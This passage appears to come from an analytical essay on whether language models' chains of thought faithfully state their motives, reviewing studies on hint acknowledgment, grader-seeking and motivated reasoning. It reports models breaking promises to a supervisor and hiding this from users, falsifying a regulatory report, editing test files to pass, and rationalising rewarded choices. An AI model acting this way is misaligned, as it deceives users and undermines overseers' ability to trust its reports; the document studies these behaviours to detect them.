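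faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

Suppose ten chains end with the hinted answer and two of them mention the hint. With one draw, the probability of finding a mention is 0.2. Four chains can be drawn in 210 ways, 70 of which include no mention, so faithful@4 is 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67. With eight draws, it is about 0.98. If none of the ten chains mentions the hint, the measure is 0 for any number of draws.

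With the professor hint, faithful@k rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16 for one model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. With the metadata and black-squares hints, it barely changed for these three models. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models may treat a person's recommendation as something worth acknowledging, unlike a label or a mark. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness.

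The rise from 0.2 to 0.98 in the small example shows why this conclusion is premature. If some chains mention the hint and others don't, drawing more chains always makes it more likely that at least one will. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure might just pick out the occasional faithful chain, but reply that faithfulness occurring at random wouldn't produce a steady rise. In fact, it would produce one. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in sixteen chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89.

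They also argue that random faithfulness would produce similar curves for every kind of hint, but the curves can differ greatly if the model mentions some hints more often than others. In their experiment with one chain per question, gemma-3-4b-it switched to the professor's answer on 1,427 questions from a set of school science questions, and mentioned the professor on 246 of them, about 17%. With the metadata hint, it switched on 2,282 questions and mentioned the hint on only 10, about 0.4%. If every chain mentioned the hint at these rates, the probability of at least one mention in sixteen chains would be about 0.95 for the professor hint and 0.07 for the metadata hint. This is roughly the pattern they found, and it doesn't require any hidden reasoning about the professor in the chains that don't mention him.

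These rates are uncertain. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether a chain acknowledged the hint's influence. When they checked 100 chains by hand, they found that the model had identified only 31% of the chains that acknowledged it, although its verdicts matched theirs on 80% of the chains overall.

There is also a difference between what a model could have written and what its reader saw. An overseer who generates sixteen chains will probably learn about the professor from one of them, but a user who reads a single chain that doesn't mention him will not, even though another attempt might have mentioned him.

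### What the mediation analysis adds

Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that chains which don't mention a hint can still affect the answer. A hint might influence the answer directly, without the written reasoning playing any part, or it might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate these effects, they paired questions with chains that didn't originally go with them.

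Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 when its prompt contains the plain question and the chain of thought it wrote for that question. If adding the hint while keeping the same chain raises the probability to 0.35, the direct effect is 0.25. If keeping the plain question but substituting the chain the model wrote with the hint present raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30. The question has no hint in this second case, so any change must come from the written reasoning.

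With the professor hint, all three small models showed a clear indirect effect on every set of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. This effect was larger than the direct effect for some combinations of model and questions and smaller for others. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with the metadata hint, and smaller with black squares. The chains influenced answers both by making the hinted option more likely and by making the other options less likely.

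So these chains had some influence on the answers, which counts against treating them all like Case 4, where the stated reason had no effect. But this doesn't show that they resemble Case 1, because reasoning can influence an answer even when the hint has distorted that reasoning, as in Case 3. Some of Zaman and Srivastava's examples look like Case 3. In one, the model takes an "electrical path" to be a physical path that has to be kept clear. In another, it skips options that it had considered correctly without the hint.

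Barez and colleagues describe a more extreme example from Lindsey and colleagues. A model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value of 0.8. Adding "I also considered the hint" would not correct this explanation, because the derivation itself misstates where the 0.8 came from.

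Part of the disagreement is about the word "complete". In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a chain of thought is complete if it captures all the information in the prompt that matters to the answer. If the hint can affect the answer without passing through the chain, the chain is incomplete. But a chain could meet this definition without ever naming the hint, as long as the hint's whole influence passed through the written steps. In Case 3, for example, the agent's wish for approval might influence its decision partly by inflating its estimates of the risk, but a reader who saw only the estimates wouldn't know that the wish had inflated them. To avoid misleading the reader, the agent has to name the influence, even if all of it passes through what the agent writes.

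Zaman and Srivastava make a similar distinction when they say that a reader may be able to reproduce a model's answer from a chain that doesn't mention the hint. This is true, but the reader may still be wrong about how the model would answer without the hint. In the hint test, a reader who expected the same answer would always be wrong, because the test counts only questions that the model answered differently without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the written reasoning is false or had no effect on the answer, but by the criterion above, the incomplete explanation is misleading even if the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

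### The answers that do not change

The hint test counts only answers that change, so it leaves out situations like Case 1, where the omitted motive made no difference. On the same school science questions, one of the small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, switched to the professor's answer on only 161 of 2,376. Zaman and Srivastava also dropped any question on which fewer than 32 of the 128 chains ended with the hinted answer when they calculated faithful@k. These choices are sensible if the aim is to be sure that the hint made a difference.

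Other methods that look for what an answer needs have a similar problem. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shortens chains of thought by removing steps that the model doesn't need to reach the correct answer. On one set of school maths problems, this reduced the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90% to 97%. This works well for solving problems, but a rule of this kind would not reliably preserve an agent's reasons. In Case 1, if the rule tested the user's benefit first, it would remove that reason, because approval is enough for the run. Approval would then be necessary and would stay. If the rule tested approval first, only the user's benefit would be left.

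A researcher could imitate Case 1 by making the professor recommend the answer that the model would have given anyway. But the model would give that answer whether or not the recommendation influenced it. If its reasoning didn't mention the professor, it might have left out a real influence, or there might have been none. To find out which, the researcher would need evidence from other choices, such as tasks that change the model's beliefs about what earns approval but keep the rest of the problem the same.

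## Testing stated reasons against reward-seeking in language models

A researcher can change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its choices change too. Watching its ordinary behaviour isn't enough when the grader rewards what the user wants. Suppose the coding agent is either well-meaning, and runs the full suite for the user's sake, or a reward-seeker that runs it only for approval. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is a reward-seeker, given that it ran the suite, are

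P(seeker | run) / P(well-meaning | run) = [P(run | seeker) / P(run | well-meaning)] × [P(seeker) / P(well-meaning)].

If the grader rewards full runs, both kinds of agent run the suite every time. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the odds stay the same even after a thousand runs. An agent with both motives would be just as hard to pick out. Further training doesn't help either because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly earns high reward, so training doesn't penalise it.

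The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to state the new belief in its prompt. Højmark and colleagues did this by telling models that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. Some models took the conflict to be a test. One decided to follow the users because it thought graders would reward that.

Reading a model's chain of thought isn't enough to determine whether it acted to seek reward, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. According to Anthropic, the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When a model does write about its grader, its reasoning often doesn't clearly match what it then does, so it is hard to say that the reasoning caused the action.

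### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them, which means training them further, on invented documents. Their first experiments concerned harmless matters of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a loop. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
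2. A language model expands each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, which don't mention anyone's preferences.
5. They subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first copy's.

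A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against fictional EU laws, which they expected to matter least. The documents never show models following anyone's preferences, because a model that read such examples might simply imitate them.

The test includes a second authority because of a problem in early trials. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that an EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must want them too, and used them. Similarly, a well-meaning model that learned only what graders reward might infer that users want the same thing. If the documents also say that users want the opposite, the model can't serve users by following the grader.

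To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users.

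### Broken promises and reward hacking

They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another experiment concerned honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to use a certain editing tool to finish a coding task, but it could get permission to work only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and broke it.

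| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report. In one transcript of the promise task, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's demand for honesty and reasoned about how graders usually scored its work. It then made the promise and broke it. In its message to the user, it left out both the broken promise and the motive that appeared in its chain of thought.

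The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before fine-tuning, so the belief that graders reward completion left its behaviour almost unchanged. The other copy changed much more and mostly stopped breaking promises. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than that checkpoint did before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient regardless of which authority they described as wanting it.

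Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to its grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded a version of gpt-oss-120b for passing tests until it learned to edit the test files, a form of reward hacking. On short Python tasks, the mean shift towards the grader's preference between comprehensions and loops was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents did not mention editing tests, which suggests that these models had learned something more general than a few ways to cheat.

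The trend in o3 may have other explanations. Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their reasoning, so they may just have remembered the claims better. When Højmark and colleagues counted only the samples in which a model recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But on each of the ten sets of tasks they had added for o3, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples. The trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple.

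### What the gap leaves open

Late in training, then, the o3 model tended to follow its grader when the grader and the leadership disagreed. An agent whose decision is overdetermined faces no such disagreement, since its user and its grader both favour the full suite. The question is whether concern for the user would have been enough if the grader had scored either choice the same. Setting the motives against each other is closer to Herman's test, in which cheating becomes more profitable for the shopkeeper.

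A little algebra shows what the method can't determine. Højmark and colleagues usually compare rates in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Let *b* be the log-odds that the model breaks its promise when neither authority has any influence. On this scale, let *a* be the influence of the grader's preference and *r* the influence of the leadership's. If these influences simply add, the log-odds are *b* + *a* − *r* when the grader wants completion and *b* − *a* + *r* when the leadership does. The gap is therefore

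(*b* + *a* − *r*) − (*b* − *a* + *r*) = 2(*a* − *r*).

For the late checkpoint, rates of 87% and 9% give a gap of about 4.2, so *a* − *r* is about 2.1. *a* could be 2.1 and *r* could be 0, which would mean that the leadership's wish for honesty has no influence. *a* could equally be 5.1 and *r* could be 3, which would mean that the leadership's wish could raise an even chance of keeping the promise to about 95% if the grader were indifferent. The same problem arises with the weights in the four cases. Weights of 4 for the user's benefit and 12 for approval differ by 8, as do weights of 14 and 22, but the user's benefit is sufficient alone only in the second pair.

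For the early checkpoint, *a* − *r* is only about 0.4. The rise to 2.1 could mean that the grader gained influence or that the leadership lost it. The experiments on coding style support the first explanation. If the leadership alone had lost influence, the model would have moved towards the preferences of users and the EU when these conflicted with the leadership's, but it moved comparatively little. Still, the leadership, users and the EU could all have lost influence together.

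A large gap doesn't even show that the model weighed both preferences. A model that never considers what users want may write the same code as one that considers it but cares more about the grader. On the four sets of tasks where Højmark and colleagues checked whose preferences the o3 checkpoints mentioned in their reasoning, the grader's came up far more often than anyone else's, which almost never came up.

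### A two-by-two design

To test whether one motive is sufficient alone, researchers would have to remove the other motive rather than set it against the first. They could do this with a design that is inferred from the method of Højmark and colleagues but is not part of it. They would fine-tune four copies of the coding agent. Two copies would learn that undetected bugs in payment code harm users, and the other two that a later check catches every bug before it does harm. In each pair, one copy would learn that graders reward full test runs, and the other that graders score full and short runs alike.

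The table shows what each agent would do, with its support for the full suite in brackets. As before, an agent runs the full suite if that support reaches 10.

| What the copy believes | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs harm users, and graders reward full runs | Full suite (23) | Full suite (16) | Full suite (23) | Full suite (12) |
| Bugs harm users, but graders are indifferent | Full suite (11) | Short tests (4) | Short tests (3) | Full suite (11) |
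| Bugs are harmless, but graders reward full runs | Full suite (12) | Full suite (12) | Full suite (at least 12) | Full suite (12) |
| Bugs are harmless, and graders are indifferent | Short tests (0) | Short tests (0) | Short tests (0) | Short tests (0) |

The second row shows whether the user's benefit is sufficient alone, and the third whether approval is. Real models don't act the same way every time, so researchers would compare rates. If an agent ran the full suite 95% of the time with both motives, 90% with either one and 5% with neither, each motive would be roughly sufficient alone. If the agent ran the full suite only 30% of the time when concern for the user was its only motive, that concern wouldn't be sufficient alone.

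Højmark and colleagues ran several checks on their own method that suggest how this method could go wrong. Their early trials show that leaving a motive out of the documents isn't enough to remove it, because a model may guess what an unmentioned authority wants, so the documents have to say that graders are indifferent.

Researchers also cannot assume that a model will remember everything it reads. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership read that the leadership preferred loops and EU law favoured comprehensions. When asked what EU law favoured, it answered correctly only 27% of the time. Sometimes it recalled both preferences and gave the leadership's anyway. When researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it was right every time. All four copies should therefore read the same amount about users and about graders, and researchers should test what each copy remembers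 before comparing behaviour.

The promise experiment also suggests that the baseline should be the copy in the last row, which was also given documents about bugs and graders, rather than the original model, because the documents may change behaviour just by making a topic salient. The task must also require real effort. Choosing single quotes over double quotes takes a model no extra effort, so even a very weak preference could be sufficient alone, but it might not be enough to motivate an hour of testing.

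The design can't separate Case 1 from Case 4, or Case 2 from Case 3. To tell Case 1 from Case 4, researchers could check whether the copy with both motives still runs a longer suite, as in the earlier test for idle motives.

For Cases 2 and 3, researchers could ask the two copies that believe bugs are harmful to estimate the risk of a bug in the same code. In Case 3, the copy that expects approval should give a higher estimate. But graders' preference for full runs can itself be evidence of danger, so the documents would need to give graders an unrelated reason for rewarding them.

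### Motivated reasoning after training

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, can produce biased reasoning of roughly this kind. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) call reasoning motivated when the reasoner works towards a desired outcome, for example by emphasising the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, since a chain of thought could record a model's reasoning perfectly and still mislead its reader because the reasoning itself was biased.

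The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending a risky option, a safe option, a smaller payoff now, or a larger payoff later. They then tested each trained model with a "constitution", a set of instructions to do the opposite of what they had rewarded.

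As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and their reasoning became more motivated. A model trained to play safe justified doing so under a constitution that favoured risk, and a model trained to take risks justified taking them under one that favoured safety. This resembles how participants changed their criteria for a police chief to suit the male candidate. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness and lead to change.

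To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them independently scored 50 examples from one setting. The two sets of scores matched exactly for 27 examples and were within one point for 46. The scorers agreed well about how the reasoning looked, but neither could see what had caused the answers.

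The prompts may have encouraged the models to justify themselves. Except in the setting with harmful requests, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the correct response was before it worked through the constitution. When they simply told the models to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

Comparing a model before and after training is a rough version of Test B, since the untrained model lacks the preference that training adds. The comparison doesn't show whether the justifications helped produce the answers, as in Case 3, or came after the answers were already determined, as in Case 4.

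The models may not have been seeking reward, either. Howe and Carroll changed which answers earned reward, but not what the models believed about a grader. A model could have learned from this training to prefer safe options, and reasoned in a biased way to satisfy that preference, without representing a grader. Its explanation would then omit the learned preference rather than a wish for approval.

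### Detecting motivated reasoning from activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may show what its written reasoning leaves out. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether a hint would change a model's answer. They used three small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, and kept only chains of thought that didn't mention the hint.

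The researchers labelled each answer by comparing it with the model's answer without the hint. An answer was "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept an answer other than the hinted one, and "aligned" if it chose the hinted option both times.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated answers from the other two kinds with an AUC of 65% to 82%. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%. The probes did clearly better than guessing, but they made too many mistakes to be reliable for judging a single answer. In both this study and Howe and Carroll's, language models that checked the written reasoning sometimes missed the bias, so reading the text isn't a safe alternative.

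Other probes predicted which option the hint had favoured. On one set of questions, a probe for Qwen-3-8B was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Accuracy at the end was often high even when the model hadn't followed the hint. So a model can represent a hint without acting on it, just as Mary could know that volunteering would help her get a university place without volunteering for that reason.

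An overdetermined answer would count as "aligned", because it is the same with and without the hint. A probe trained on these labels therefore learns to group it with answers that the hint didn't influence. The probes predict whether the hint was a but-for cause. A similar probe for graders would miss the approval in Case 1. The labels are also based on one answer per prompt, so a hint that raised the chance of an answer from 55% to 95% could count as having made no difference.

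Another sign of motivated reasoning is settling on an answer too soon. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stopped chains of thought after each step and measured how committed the model already was to an answer. Their measure uses entropy, which is low when the model gives most of the probability to a few possible outputs.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on maths problems with a flawed grader that accepted both the right answer and any number divisible by 5. Models that exploited a flaw or a hint tended to be confident early, while confidence rose more gradually in honest solutions. For one small model, this difference distinguished exploits from honest solutions with an AUC that ranged from 64% on programming problems with an explicit hint to about 90% on maths problems with the flawed grader.

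This test also misses overdetermined answers. If the correct answer is 45, a model might give it because it solved the problem, because 45 is divisible by 5, or for both reasons. Zhang and colleagues count an answer in this experiment as a shortcut only if a sound grader would reject it, so 45 would not count, whatever the model's reason for giving it.

Researchers would probably have to change a model's activations, as well as read them, to learn whether an unnecessary motive was active. Højmark and colleagues cite such an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In Case 1, suppressing the approval motive would make no difference at the usual threshold. But if a longer test suite raised the threshold to 15, the agent would run that suite only with both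 motives active. If researchers suppressed one motive, the agent would run the short tests instead, which would show that the suppressed motive had been contributing.

### Asking models about their priorities

Asking a model how much each motive mattered would be simpler, but its answer is useful only if someone can check it against the motives' real influence. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a known authority allow a limited check. Højmark and colleagues asked these models which authority they tried to please, although their training had included no such questions. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the authorities wanted different things.

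| Trained to please | Named that authority when asked | Acted on its preference |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

All three models usually named the right authority, but their answers made them sound more single-minded than they were. Part of the difference comes from actions that matched no authority's preference. The questions also asked for only one authority, so a model that cared most about the grader and a little less about users could correctly answer "the grader" every time. Such answers show a model's first priority, but not whether its second would have been enough on its own to produce the same action.

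Models' reports about their own reasoning can also be uninformative. Zhang and colleagues asked models partway through a solution to rate numerically how confident they were that the answer would pass. On maths problems with the flawed grader, these ratings distinguished shortcuts from honest solutions no better than guessing, although the entropy measure, which uses the model's output probabilities, distinguished them well.

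The two-by-two design would make a better test of self-knowledge, because it turns a claim about motives into a prediction. Researchers could ask the copy with both motives how often it would run the full suite if graders were indifferent, and how often it would if bugs were harmless. They could then compare its answers with what the copies in the second and third rows do. If the agent correctly predicted that it would spend an hour testing for harmless bugs just because graders reward testing, it could have told the user that approval was one of its motives.
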